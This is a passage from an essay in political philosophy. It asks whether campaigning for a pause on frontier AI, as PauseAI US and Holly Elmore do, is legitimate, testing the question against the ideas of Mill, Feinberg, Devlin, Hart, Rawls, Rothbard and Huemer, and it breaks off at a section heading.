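# Opposing a technology you do not want: is the advocacy legitimate, and what does that mean for pausing frontier AI?

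## What the dispute is about

Some people hold that anyone may campaign against a technology they do not want. Others reply that such a campaign is legitimate only if its members can show that the technology harms other people, or that building it is itself a kind of violence. This is a disagreement in political philosophy that could arise over any invention. It has become a practical one in artificial intelligence (AI) because some campaigners want governments to stop companies from building more powerful systems.

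Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, put the first view in an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She said that people in technology circles, including libertarians, assume developers have a right to build "whatever they want", so anyone who objects needs a "huge compelling reason to stop them". She rejected that assumption and said separately that a compelling reason to stop AI developers already exists. If developers have no such right, opponents of any technology can make their case with less than proof of catastrophe. If AI is dangerous enough, the right hardly matters for AI, but that argument doesn't help opponents of less dangerous technologies.

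Elmore argued against the supposed right at more length in her essay *Cutting AI Safety down to size*. She wrote that nobody needs "extraordinary circumstances" to tell people they may not build something "dangerous or sufficiently disruptive". Governments regulate kitchens, even though any one sandwich from a dirty kitchen probably won't poison anyone. She argued that the belief that developers may carry on unless their product is going to kill everyone is a political value, not a discovery about AI. Her claim is about danger and disruption, so it is narrower than the view that dislike is enough. Someone who opposes a technology only because he finds it ugly or degrading needs a broader claim.

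It is hard to say how many people hold the view Elmore attacks. A commenter on the essay with several years in the AI safety community did not recognise her description. The commenter had often heard people say that even a 1, 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe justifies taking AI very seriously, and could not find anyone who dismissed a larger risk on libertarian grounds. Elmore offered one example but dropped it when the commenter disputed it. The broader worry about state control does have defenders. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that classical liberalism is how societies have coped well with fast-changing, uncertain processes. She also complains that critics wrongly portray advocates of AI safety as enemies of technology.

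### What PauseAI US asks for

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the training of stronger ones. In training, a company runs enormous amounts of data through specialised computer chips to produce a new system. Future of Life Institute's February 2024 podcast *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* defined the frontier by systems that cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The wider PauseAI movement used a different threshold. PauseAI (2024) proposed halting the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, a model that OpenAI had released the year before. Companies have since trained far more powerful systems, so a pause today would have to start from a higher threshold.

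PauseAI US mainly wants an international treaty. Elmore would model it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states agree to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though she told the Future of Life Institute podcast that AI might need closer monitoring and an agency to enforce the rules. Governments would most likely enforce the treaty by controlling chips. Elmore pointed out in an interview for WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026) that AI companies need vast numbers of chips and very few firms can make them, so governments could limit production and track existing chips. In the meantime, PauseAI US also wants federal and state safeguards on frontier development.

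In early 2024 she told The Inside View that democratic government was the only means of stopping AI progress she would endorse, and that her group would avoid violence and disruption. Two years later, in Shapira's interview *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she again said she wanted to act "through elected governments, through democracy, through diplomacy". By then she had moved from San Francisco to Washington, and her group was spending less effort on protests outside AI companies and more on helping voters talk to their representatives.

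How long a pause would last and whether one country should go first are less settled than the slogan "Pause AI" suggests. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she said the pause would end when representative oversight exists and development can go on safely. But she calls the pause indefinite, declines to give companies a list of conditions for ending it, and accepts that it might never end, because nobody may ever find a safe method. PauseAI wrote in 2024 that individual countries, above all the United States, can and should pause right now, but added that no country will hold back for long if its rivals do not. In June 2025, Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that a unilateral pause "isn't something PauseAI advocates", though she was not against one herself. All these statements agree on the treaty.

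PauseAI US's demand for a halt also goes further than most concern about AI. In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the means to slow down later.

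### Why nobody can opt out alone

A person who dislikes AI can refuse to use a chatbot, but that will do little to protect her if her employer replaces her with software or a criminal uses AI to defraud her. If a company loses control of a very powerful system, the harm will not be limited to its customers. Economists call such effects on people outside a transaction externalities. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Elmore objected that developers have no right to take this risk "on everyone else's behalf". She said she would feel quite different if the people of the world had considered the danger and voted to accept it, although she would still argue against them.

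People cannot opt out of a halt either. If governments halt frontier AI, that includes a patient whom an AI-designed drug would have saved. Elmore's interviewer raised a version of this problem, asking what would happen if a pandemic arrived during a century-long pause. She answered that rushing is the greater danger. She may be right, but that is a judgement about the size of the risks. Because nobody can opt out, people have to settle the matter together, but that doesn't determine which way they should settle it.

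### The argument and the objection

In its strongest form, the argument for the campaigners runs as follows.

1. The most capable AI systems will affect nearly everyone, including people who never agreed to them and cannot avoid the effects.
2. People who must live with the results of a decision may try to influence it by peaceful means, such as speech, protest, petition, lobbying and voting.
3. To ask an elected government to halt the work is to use those means.
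4. So people who do not want more capable AI may campaign for a halt, whatever their reason.
5. Nobody has a right to build that is so strong that only an extraordinary danger can override it.
6. So an elected government may order a halt on weaker grounds than proof of an extraordinary danger.

The argument has two conclusions, at lines 4 and 6, and people often defend one when someone has attacked the other. Line 4 does not depend on line 5, so someone who thinks developers have a very strong right to build can still accept that their neighbours may argue for changing the law. Elmore's remarks about rights mostly defend lines 5 and 6.

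The objection also comes in steps.

1. A legal halt is a threat of force: a developer who ignores it faces fines, then the loss of equipment, and in the end prison.
2. Force against a person needs a justification, and other people's dislike of what the person is doing does not supply one.
3. What does supply one is that the person is harming others, or has started to use force or fraud.
4. Training an AI system does neither of these things, unless someone shows otherwise.
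5. So a halt that rests on dislike would wrong the developers.
6. Whoever asks the state to wrong someone takes part in the wrong.
7. So a campaign for a halt is illegitimate until the campaigners show harm or violence.

This is a serious argument. If dislike were enough for a ban, nobody could count on being left alone with a harmless but unpopular project, such as a small sect's meeting house or an odd machine in a shed. Line 3 combines John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, with the libertarian non-aggression principle, which allows force only against those who start force or fraud. Line 4 leaves the burden of proof with the opponents, while Elmore thinks the developers should carry it.

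An opponent can answer the objection by saying that a risk of harm counts as harm, or that harm is not the only thing that justifies a law. She can also accept the argument through line 5 and reject line 6, since only line 6 is a complaint about the people who ask for the law and not just about the law.

### Four different acts

Both arguments conflate four ways people oppose a technology: saying they do not want it, campaigning against it, enacting a ban, and enforcing the ban.

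Suppose a company plans a factory at the edge of a town. A resident tells her neighbours she does not want it, prints posters and collects signatures. The council votes to refuse a permit, and when the company starts digging anyway, the police clear the site. If the council had promised the company a permit the year before, its vote broke that promise, but the resident did nothing wrong by collecting signatures. If she invented the figures on her posters, her campaign was dishonest, but the council may still have had good reasons of its own to refuse. If an officer hit a driver who had already climbed down from his digger, the enforcement was at fault, but that has no bearing on whether the town should have a factory.

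People who argue about a pause draw these distinctions when they are careful. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, a 2023 conversation that also included jacobjacob, Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had come to think that pausing would be better than not pausing, but he doubted that campaigning for a pause would make the world better. Elmore knew a protest organiser who was not sure that a pause was good but was more confident that campaigning for one was.

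A campaign may also have effects different from those of the law it asks for. PauseAI US says on its fundraising page that most of its good effect will probably come from shifting the range of policies people are willing to discuss, so that milder safety measures can pass. If so, proving that a global halt would be unjust does not by itself show that the campaign does harm.

### Three senses of "legitimate"

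When someone calls a campaign illegitimate, the word can mean at least three things.

A demand is legitimate in the sense of *permissible to campaign for* when nobody may rightly silence or punish people for making it. This standard has to be low because people need to be able to argue for policies that turn out to be mistaken.

Advocacy is legitimate in the sense of *supported by an acceptable reason* when the campaigners give reasons that others ought to take seriously, even if those reasons don't convince them. "The fumes will reach the school" is such a reason, but "I have never liked the owner" is not.

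Advocacy is legitimate in the sense of *just if enacted* when the resulting law would not wrong the people it binds. A law can pass this test even if some of its supporters had bad reasons, and sincere support does not guarantee that it passes.

Miles came close to separating the first two when he said he would like to see a group of proud Luddites, people who oppose where technology in general is going. He thought they were wrong and wanted to argue with them, but he also said "they're not bad people and they're not crazy", and he wanted their position in the public debate.

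Each version of the objection needs one of these senses, and the objector has to show something different each time.

| What the objector says | Sense of "legitimate" | What the objector has to show |
|---|---|---|
| "You have no business campaigning for this." | Permissible to campaign for | That the speech, petition or protest itself wrongs someone |
| "You just don't like it." | Supported by an acceptable reason | That the campaigners have no grounds others should weigh |
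| "Developers have a right to build." | Just if enacted | That the right exists and outweighs the grounds for a halt |
| "You are calling for violence." | Just if enacted, then permissible to campaign for | That the halt would be unjust force, and that asking for it is also wrong |

In 2024, Elmore was answering the complaint that developers have a right to build. That complaint is about whether a law is just, which is reasonable to argue about, and an objector can make it without denying anyone's right to campaign.

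The charge of violence is the most ambitious of the four, because it depends on the claim that whoever asks for an unjust law takes part in the injustice. The claim is partly right, since a man who campaigns to have his neighbours expelled for their religion deserves blame, whether or not he succeeds. But blaming him does not mean he had no right to speak. The claim also applies to ordinary politics. People disagree about whether taxes, drug laws, borders and military service are just, and in each dispute one side or the other is asking the state to use force unjustly. If asking for an unjust law were impermissible, citizens would have to settle what justice requires before they could argue about it.

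## Must opponents show harm to others?

The objection to a halt relies partly on the harm principle, which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that we are not justified in coercing someone just because it would be good for him or because everyone else thinks he is acting foolishly or wrongly.

Mill objected to treating one's own taste as a reason for a law. If people support a preference only by pointing out that others share it, he wrote, "it is still only many people's liking instead of one". A campaign whose only argument is "we do not want this technology" seems to be exactly what he objected to. But his principle helps AI developers less than that suggests.

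### What Mill's principle restricts

Mill's principle restricts coercion and leaves persuasion alone. He wrote that the reasons that cannot justify compelling a man are still good reasons for "remonstrating with him, or reasoning with him". Someone who finds AI degrading may therefore say so to the engineers who build it, refuse to use it and urge others to refuse, without showing that it harms anyone. But Mill counted the pressure of public opinion as coercion, alongside legal penalties. He let people avoid a man whose conduct disgusted them, but not set out to punish him for it if it hurt nobody else. Campaigners who wanted to make engineers outcasts would therefore have to show that the engineers' work harms others. They could petition for a law without showing this, but enacting the law would require it.

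Mill discussed agitation against a trade. He argued that people may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

Mill also treated commerce differently from private life. "Trade is a social act," he wrote, because selling to the public affects other people's interests, so society has authority in principle over the seller's conduct. He favoured free trade because it gives people cheaper and better goods, not because sellers have a right to be left alone. He had no doubt that governments could make rules to prevent food adulteration, ensure sanitation and protect workers in dangerous jobs, so he would have accepted the kitchen inspections that Elmore mentioned. A company that trains an AI system in order to sell it is trading, and can't claim the sovereignty that Mill gave each person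 over "his own body and mind".

This does not let governments impose any restriction they like. Mill thought that some restrictions on sellers wrong the buyers. His examples included the Maine Law, an American state's ban on selling alcohol, and China's ban on importing opium, both meant to keep people from getting something they wanted. If a law stops companies from training stronger AI, a doctor or a novelist who wanted to use it can make the same complaint. Mill also warned that damage, or the probability of damage, is necessary to justify interference but not enough. Society must still work out whether interfering would do more good than leaving the matter alone.

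### Feinberg's account of harm

Mill never said precisely what harm is. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg started from the usual legal idea that to harm someone is to invade one of his interests. A person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Feinberg distinguished welfare interests, in things people need whatever their plans, such as health and enough money, from ulterior interests, in long-term aims such as writing a book, raising a family or advancing a cause. Wanting something badly does not by itself create an interest. A football fan who has not bet on the match may be miserable when his team loses, but Feinberg did not count disappointment alone as harm.

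In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg added that the setback must be wrongful. So one person harms another, in the sense that matters for the law, when three conditions are met.

1. The victim has a real stake in something and does not merely wish for it.
2. The other person's conduct sets that stake back.
3. The conduct wrongs the victim, by violating his rights.

In his chapter on crime in Burra's course reader *HUL 360* (2018), John Kleinig points out that this formula is of little use until we know which interests count. A thief has an interest in keeping what he stole, but the law does not protect that interest.

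The formula does resolve some cases. A man who can't bear the thought of machines writing poetry has a strong desire, but unless he is a poet or a publisher, he probably has no stake in the matter. A campaigner who has spent ten years trying to stop AI has a stake, because Feinberg lists advancing a cause among the ulterior interests, and every new model sets that interest back. An engineer who has spent ten years building AI has the opposite stake. Since neither had a right to win, neither harms the other just by winning.

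Feinberg treated offence separately from harm. Disgust, shock and embarrassment are unpleasant, but they usually pass without affecting a person's health, money or plans. In *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg included offence to others, alongside harm, as a ground on which liberals let the law act. That could support rules about what people have to see, such as obscene AI-generated pictures on a billboard. It gives little support to a ban on training, which happens inside a data centre where nobody has to see it.

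Losing to a competitor can be a serious setback without being a wrong. Mill gave the examples of people who fail in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination, and held that society gives them no right against that loss unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. Cornell's *Competition Wrongs* likewise accepts that a business that ruins its rivals with a better product or a lower price is not accountable to them.

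### Jobs, ways of life and political power

Suppose a translator loses her clients to an AI system. Her income is a welfare interest, and losing it may be as bad for her as an injury. But if the clients preferred something cheaper, nobody has wronged her by that alone. She might show that the AI company wronged her in another way, such as by copying her translations when it had no right to. That would support compensation, or a rule about what companies may copy, more directly than it would support a limit on how capable AI systems can be.

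Mill gives her a better argument. He defended competition because he thought it better "for the general interest of mankind" that people compete without worrying about the losses they cause each other, not because they have a right to cause them. That is plausible when a clerk who fails one examination can try another trade. If AI did nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people, there might be no other trade to try, and Mill's reason would no longer apply. Even then, a ban would not automatically follow, because clashes of interest often arise from bad social institutions, as Mill remarked, and a society could keep the technology and share the money.

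The loss of a way of life is harder to count as a harm. A man who has restored furniture by hand for thirty years, among people who value the work, has an ulterior interest in that life continuing. But it continued because other people chose to buy the furniture and learn the craft, and he had no right to have them keep doing so. Complaints that AI makes people shallow or dependent have a different problem. Feinberg argued that making someone's character worse harms him only if he already has an interest in being good. A contented man who lets a chatbot do all his thinking is not harmed in this sense, even if it saddens his friends, unless it also damages something else he cares about. Feinberg accepted that corrupting a child can harm her parents if they have a strong stake in how she turns out, so parents have a better complaint than strangers.

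Mill harshly criticized attempts to avoid such difficulties by inventing a right. A temperance campaigner claimed that the drink trade violated his "social rights" by creating disorder and weakening the society he depended on. Mill answered that this theory gives each of us a right that everyone else behave exactly as they ought, which would justify any violation of liberty. An opponent of AI who claims a right to live among people who write their own letters is open to the same objection.

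Loss of political power fits Feinberg's account best of the three. Citizens have a right to an equal vote and an interest in that vote having some effect. If a government used AI to rig elections, or to police a population without anyone's cooperation, it would set back that interest and violate that right. The link to training is weaker, because a company that trains a system has not yet taken power from anyone, and somebody may have to misuse the system first. Kleinig notes that the law sometimes holds people responsible for distant harms, as when one person supplies the gun that another fires. The campaigner must also show domination, not just a change in who wins, because voters lose influence whenever their neighbours organise better.

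All these verdicts rely on views about what people have a right to, and the harm principle does not supply those views. Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that "harm" gets its specific meaning from the moral theory around it. A libertarian who thinks a company may do as it likes with its own computers and a trade unionist who thinks workers have a claim on their trade can both accept the harm principle and still disagree about the translator.

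### Devlin, Hart and shared morals

In 1957 a British government committee recommended that Parliament stop punishing homosexual acts between consenting men in private, arguing that some private morality is "not the law's business". The judge Patrick Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, replied that nobody can mark off such a private area in advance. He thought a society would disintegrate without shared ideas about how to behave as well as about politics, and that it may therefore use the law to protect its morality, just as it uses the law against treason.

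Opponents of AI could use Devlin's argument, but they would have to meet a high standard. "It is not nearly enough to say that a majority dislike a practice," he said. People must feel real reprobation and have deliberately judged that the practice injures society. He proposed to find out what society thinks by imagining whether any jury of twelve people drawn at random could agree after discussing the matter, rather than by counting heads. He also wanted the law to be slow to act on new moral questions, because indignation may fade within a generation and leave behind a law that is hard to repeal.

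The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered him in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963). Hart separated positive morality, which a group actually accepts, from critical morality, the general principles anyone can use to judge what the group accepts. A society's approval of enforcing its morals is part of its positive morality, so it can't settle whether the society should enforce them. Hart argued that legal coercion always needs a justification because it inflicts suffering on people who disobey and restricts the freedom of people who obey out of fear.

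Devlin's justification was the danger that society would disintegrate, and Hart found no evidence for it. In the chapter that Burra reprints, Hart wrote that no reputable historian had maintained that private sexual immorality threatens a society's existence. He accepted that a society needs some shared morality, including rules against killing, stealing and dishonesty, but denied that a society is identical with the whole of its morality at a given moment. He compared a change in morals to a peaceful change of constitution, which a society can survive and even gain from. Anyone who says that AI will dissolve the bonds of society likewise needs evidence that society would disintegrate, not just that it would be very different.

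She could make a weaker claim, which Hart called the conservative thesis. This is the view, in his words as quoted in *Enforcing a Shared Morality*, that the majority's "moral environment is a thing of value to be defended from change". Hart asked in reply what makes mere conformity worth the misery of punishing people. Cuypers (2024), in *H. L. A. Hart on Legal Moralism and Social Morality*, reports that Hart also distinguished democracy from moral populism, the view that a large majority's moral opinions are beyond criticism.

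Hart widened Mill's harm principle to let the law protect people from themselves in some cases, and from public offence. Cuypers explains that, for Hart, the law may punish a bigamist because the second wedding ceremony is a public affront, not because of how he lives at home.

Philosophers have not settled the debate. Feinberg expected most readers to conclude that nothing could save Devlin's disintegration thesis. Yet Nicola Lacey notes in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* that when a journal marked the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book in 2013, well over half the contributors thought Devlin had the stronger argument. Mill's defenders have trouble with cases where almost everyone wants a law but nobody can identify a victim. Cuypers argues that the state may forbid sex with corpses even if it harms no one. A reader who agrees no longer accepts harm as the only test,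 though she need not think that distaste for chatbots is comparable.

### Rawls on reasons others can accept

The American philosopher John Rawls focused on the reasons citizens give each other for a law. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that because people in a free society will go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, those who use the state's power over others should be able to defend it with reasons the others could reasonably accept. "This system could shut down the power grid" is such a reason, but "God forbids thinking machines" is not, because it depends on a faith that others can reasonably reject. Rawls called this a duty of civility. He made it a moral duty because a legal one would conflict with freedom of speech, so a citizen who ignores it keeps her right to argue.

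Rawls applied the duty only to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice. It fell mainly on judges, officials and candidates, though he wanted voters to think as if they were legislators. He exempted discussion in churches, universities and clubs. He later let people bring religious or philosophical views into political debate, so long as they supply public reasons in due course. On ordinary matters, such as preserving wilderness or funding museums, citizens may vote according to their wider values.

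So for Rawls, much depends on whether a limit on AI is more like a limit on speech or a law creating a national park. He did not count ownership of the means of production or unlimited freedom of contract among the basic liberties, which weakens the company's case. A researcher could reply that training a system is a way of investigating the world, and that freedom of thought is one of Rawls's basic liberties. Some later writers, such as Jonathan Quong, avoid the problem by applying the duty to every law.

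### Voting on what kind of society to have

Other philosophers put more weight on who decides than on people's reasons. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argued that people sincerely disagree about justice and rights but still need common rules, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's judgement equal weight. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Thomas Christiano argued that citizens should choose society's aims, while officials and experts should find the means. He thought people should have an equal say over features of society that nobody can change for one person without changing them for everyone. Clean air is one example, and the arrival of very powerful AI is another if the campaigners are right that nobody can opt out of it.

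On this view, a community doesn't have to prove harm before it decides what kind of place to be. A town may limit the height of its buildings to keep a view, even though a tall building injures nobody. The majority's power still has limits. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Christiano argued that a democracy has no authority to take away some citizens' votes, basic liberties or economic minimum, because doing so fails to treat them publicly as equals. Waldron thought legislatures, not courts, should settle what rights people have, so for him the majority must also decide the limits of its own power.

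Voters may be expressing only hostility to how other people live. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about one's own life, from external preferences, about what other people should have or do. He argued that counting external preferences can give some people's wishes extra weight. "I don't want to spend my life dealing with machines" is a personal preference, while "I don't want lonely people to have artificial friends" is an external one. A campaigner who says "we do not want it" may be expressing either kind, and she has a better claim on her neighbours if her preference is personal. A national vote also leaves out foreigners, who would share both the dangers of AI and the losses from halting it.

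### One law, three defences

Suppose a legislature bars anyone from training an AI system with more than a set amount of computation. Supporters of the law could say that most people do not want more capable AI, that it will take away people's livelihoods, or that it puts lives in danger. Assume for now that all three statements are true.

| Whose test | "We do not want it" | "It will cost livelihoods" | "It endangers life" |
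|---|---|---|---|
| Mill | Fails | Counts as damage; the general interest then decides | Counts as damage; the law must still do more good than milder measures |
| Feinberg | Fails | Fails unless developers wrong the workers | Passes if exposing people to the danger wrongs them |
| Devlin | Fails as a moral law; arguable as regulation | Arguable as regulation | Passes |
| Rawls | Fails on fundamental matters; allowed on ordinary ones | Passes as a reason, though others may outweigh it | Passes as a reason, though others may outweigh it |
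| Waldron and Christiano | Passes if the law respects rights | Passes if the law respects rights | Passes if the law respects rights |

Devlin's answer to the first defence is the least obvious. Twelve people drawn at random would probably not agree that training a large AI system is wicked, so a law limiting computation fails as an enforcement of morals. But Devlin thought that much of the criminal law, such as speed limits, has little to do with morals, and that in such cases individual choice "must give way to the convenience of the many". If a limit on computation is like a speed limit, people's dislike of disruption might be enough to justify it. The comparison is strained, because the law would stop a company from building the system at all, whereas drivers can obey a speed limit and still get home.

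Rawls and Feinberg reach different conclusions about livelihoods because they were testing different things. People of any religion can see why someone needs an income, so defending the law as a way to protect livelihoods gives citizens a reason they can weigh, even if no developer has wronged anyone. A patient waiting for a new drug can accept that jobs matter and still vote against the law. This defence also fits this particular law badly, because a limit on computation could block a huge system for studying proteins that replaces nobody and permit a small one that replaces every worker in a call centre.

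Danger to life is the strongest of the three, since a person who dies loses every other interest as well. Whether exposing someone to a danger is itself a harm is a separate question. Mill would also ask whether a milder measure would work. He thought the state should ban poison if people used it only for murder, but because it also has innocent uses, he preferred labels and a register of buyers. On this reasoning, someone who fears only that criminals will misuse AI should begin by asking companies to keep records of their customers. Someone who fears that the system itself will escape control has a reason to seek stronger restrictions, because customer records would not prevent that.

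### What follows for advocacy

If the harm principle is true, a ban that rests only on dislike is unjust. People may still campaign for one, since the principle does not restrict persuasion, but if they want a just law, they need an argument about harm that other people can check.

Mixed motives make this harder. Suppose most supporters of a halt simply dislike AI, while a minority have good evidence that it is dangerous. It is more sensible to ask whether the danger justifies a law this strict, and to remove whatever only the dislike supports, than to judge the law by its supporters' motives. Mill wrote about the purpose for which society uses power, so a strict reader might condemn a law that voters passed out of dislike even if it saved lives. That would be strange, because a developer has no better claim to go on endangering people when his opponents also dislike him.

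Even if the harm principle is false, disliking a technology is not automatically enough to justify stopping it. Hart's point that legal coercion needs a justification still holds, so supporters of a halt would have to explain what is valuable about the life they are protecting and why it is worth other people's lost freedom and lost cures. They could appeal to character, community, the worth of human work, or the equal say of people who cannot avoid the outcome, but their opponents could appeal to such things too. If a majority may stop a technology because of the kind of society it wants, it may also spend public money, for the same reason, on a technology that the minority dreads.

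## Must the technology amount to violence?

Mill would let a society consider many kinds of damage when deciding whether to restrict a trade, whereas only force and fraud count under the non-aggression principle. If libertarians rely on that principle alone, their objection to campaigning for a ban has four premises.

1. A law is a threat of force against anyone who disobeys it.
2. Nobody may use force except against people who have started using it.
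3. Building a technology is not a use of force.
4. It is wrong to ask someone else to use force that you may not use yourself.

So it is wrong to campaign for a ban on a technology unless building it amounts to violence. This conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false.

### Rothbard's strict version

The American economist Murray Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, called law "the social embodiment of violence" and concluded that it should forbid only physical invasions of people or their property. He thought "harm" was too vague a test. If Bob wins the woman Jim was about to marry, he harms Jim greatly, and a firm that sells a better razor blade lowers the value of its rival's business. Neither Jim nor the rival should be able to sue, because an owner has a right to the physical integrity of his property but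 not to its price. Workers who lose their livelihoods to AI would therefore have no case for a ban, however many there were.

Rothbard also held that people may use force against an invasion that has not happened yet only if someone has committed an overt act that threatens an imminent attack. Smith may shoot first if Jones has pulled out a gun and pointed it at him, but Smith is the aggressor if he shoots Jones because he sincerely mistook a frown for the start of an attack. Rothbard quoted the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who held that the overt act "must be more than 'risky'" and that the person committing it must specifically intend a crime.

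The victim then has to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal court, even if he is only asking for money. He has to show that this defendant caused this injury, as plainly as "A hit B", and statistics are not enough. Rothbard's example was that higher rates of lung cancer among smokers do not in themselves prove that smoking causes the disease. By this standard, a forecast about an AI system that nobody has built yet is not proof.

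Suppose a company trains a large model in its own building. A neighbour who can see or smell the smoke from its generators has a case, unless the company was already polluting the air before anyone developed her land. Someone who fears that the company will lose control of the model has no case. If a criminal later uses the model to rob the neighbour, she can sue the criminal but probably not the company, since Rothbard thought car owners, not car makers, should be liable for exhaust fumes.

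Rothbard accepted that his theory rules out every safety regulation. He rejected the Clean Air Act and building codes, because a builder whose buildings are still standing has injured nobody. Anyone who uses this theory against a pause in AI must also apply it to a campaign to require fire exits. They must also rely on lawsuits after the event, since Rothbard let only victims, their heirs or people they had appointed bring a case. That may be tolerable when a building collapses, but if an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to bring a case or hear it.

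### Huemer's version from ordinary morality

In *The Problem of Political Authority*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2013) starts from judgements that most people already make. He imagines a man called Sam who demands money from his neighbours for a charity that helps his poor nephews and nieces, and who locks up anyone who refuses. Almost everyone thinks Sam is wrong, yet many of them think a government may raise money for the poor in much the same way. Huemer concludes that nothing gives governments this special permission.

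In a draft passage that the blog Bet On It reproduces, he says his libertarianism rests on three ideas: people should not attack, rob, defraud or coerce each other, except in a fairly narrow range of circumstances; governments back their laws with threats of physical force; and a government may not do what would be wrong for a private person or organisation.

To test a ban on AI, we should imagine a private person enforcing it. Suppose a woman dislikes the machine her neighbour is building in his garage and threatens to lock him in her cellar unless he stops. She is plainly wrong, and she would still be wrong if most of the street agreed with her. Huemer points out that if five of your friends want to rob you and three do not, the vote does not make the robbery permissible. This directly challenges Christiano's view that majorities may decide what kind of society to have. Huemer answers that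 people need not respect others' judgement when they know it is defective, and that a state treats citizens as inferiors when it forces them to obey its will.

Now suppose the machine might blow up the street, and the neighbour won't listen. Most people would let the woman stop him by force if her evidence was good. Huemer's theory can allow this too, because he thinks others' needs can override someone's rights if they are sufficiently important. He accepts that coercion is sometimes necessary to prevent a disaster, but he doesn't accept coercion "beyond the minimal amount necessary".

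Campaigners for a pause could therefore satisfy Huemer without showing that training an AI system is violent. They would have to show that the training might well lead to disaster, that a halt would prevent this, and that nothing milder would. His limit also applies to how long the halt lasts, because the coercion becomes wrong once it is no longer needed to prevent disaster. That is hard to reconcile with Elmore's indefinite pause.

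Ordinary morality is less helpful about small chances of enormous disasters. People know what they think about a neighbour with a bomb, but they have had little practice judging a company whose product has, say, a 2 percent chance of killing everyone within fifteen years, when experts dispute the figure.

### Laws and requests

A contributor to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority* denied the first premise. He imagined a state with good and just laws, whose subjects are so informed and rational that they obey without any threat of punishment. This may show that a state need not coerce anyone, but it does little to help campaigners. They want a halt that binds companies with a great deal of money at stake, and some of those companies would keep training if there were no penalty.

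The premise leaves out some of what opponents of AI might ask for. If they ask the government to stop subsidising data centres or buying AI systems, they are asking it to do less with money it collects by force, and a libertarian should have no complaint about that. The argument applies to demands for a ban, not to political opposition to AI in general.

The fourth premise conflicts with Rothbard's own theory. He held that words and opinions are not physical invasions, which is why he wanted to abolish libel law, and a petition consists of words. He did hold an employer responsible for an attack the employer had directed, but a citizen who signs a petition is not directing the police, and the legislature can ignore her. So even if a ban would be an invasion, nobody may use force against the people who ask for one. Rothbard could still call the petitioners immoral, since he thought lying and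 treachery were usually wrong even though the law should permit them.

### Property also depends on force

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale answered an older version of the argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). He pointed out that property consists of laws that officials enforce. A hungry man who owns nothing may be surrounded by food, but the law forbids him to eat any of it without the owner's consent. To get money for food, he has to work on terms that someone with property will accept. Hale concluded that people who want the government to leave the market alone prefer one pattern of coercion to another, rather than opposing coercion itself.

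The political philosopher G. A. Cohen later made a similar point about freedom. In his example, the state will probably remove someone who tries to pitch a tent in another person's large garden, restricting his freedom to protect the owner's. An AI company depends on the same protection. Police will remove a protester who sits down among its computers, and courts will enforce its contracts with its chip supplier. Because the state already uses force on the company's behalf, a ban on training would change whom the state uses force against.

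Libertarians answer that Cohen uses the wrong idea of freedom. In *A Response to Matt Zwolinski's Libertarianism and Liberty Essays on Libertarianism.org*, the libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester (2014) accuses Zwolinski, another libertarian philosopher, of adopting Cohen's confusion. Lester distinguishes Hobbesian freedom, which people have when nothing stops them from doing what they want, from Lockean liberty, which they have when nobody interferes with them or their property. The camper's Hobbesian freedom to use the garden clashes with the owner's freedom to keep it empty, but everyone can have Lockean liberty at once. On the Lockean view, when the police take down the tent, they protect the owner's liberty and take none from the camper, because the garden is not his.

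This answer is coherent, but it changes what the argument is about. Zwolinski, in *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, imagines a man walking across an empty field when another man jumps out of the bushes and clubs him on the head. On the libertarian view, the walker aggressed first if the other man owns the field and had not given him permission to cross it, even though the man with the club looks like the aggressor. So "aggression" means a violation of property rights, and we cannot recognise it until we know who owns what. Zwolinski (2016), in *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle*, concludes that the principle is really about protecting property.

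Under Rothbard's theory of ownership, each person owns his own body and any unowned resource that he is the first to use, and everyone else gets property from such owners by gift or trade. An opponent of AI who rejects that theory can also reject the third premise. Hale and Cohen show that a libertarian has to defend a developer's property rights and cannot simply appeal to everyone's dislike of violence. They do not show that a ban would be just, since a mugger can't defend himself by pointing out that the police use force too.

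Even a secure property right would not settle what a developer may do with its property. A gun owner may not fire into a crowd, and a company may not use its data centre to injure people. If an AI system escaped its makers' control and killed someone, the killing would violate that person's rights on any libertarian theory. The hard case is before anyone is harmed, when there is only a chance that this will happen.

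### Driving and Russian roulette

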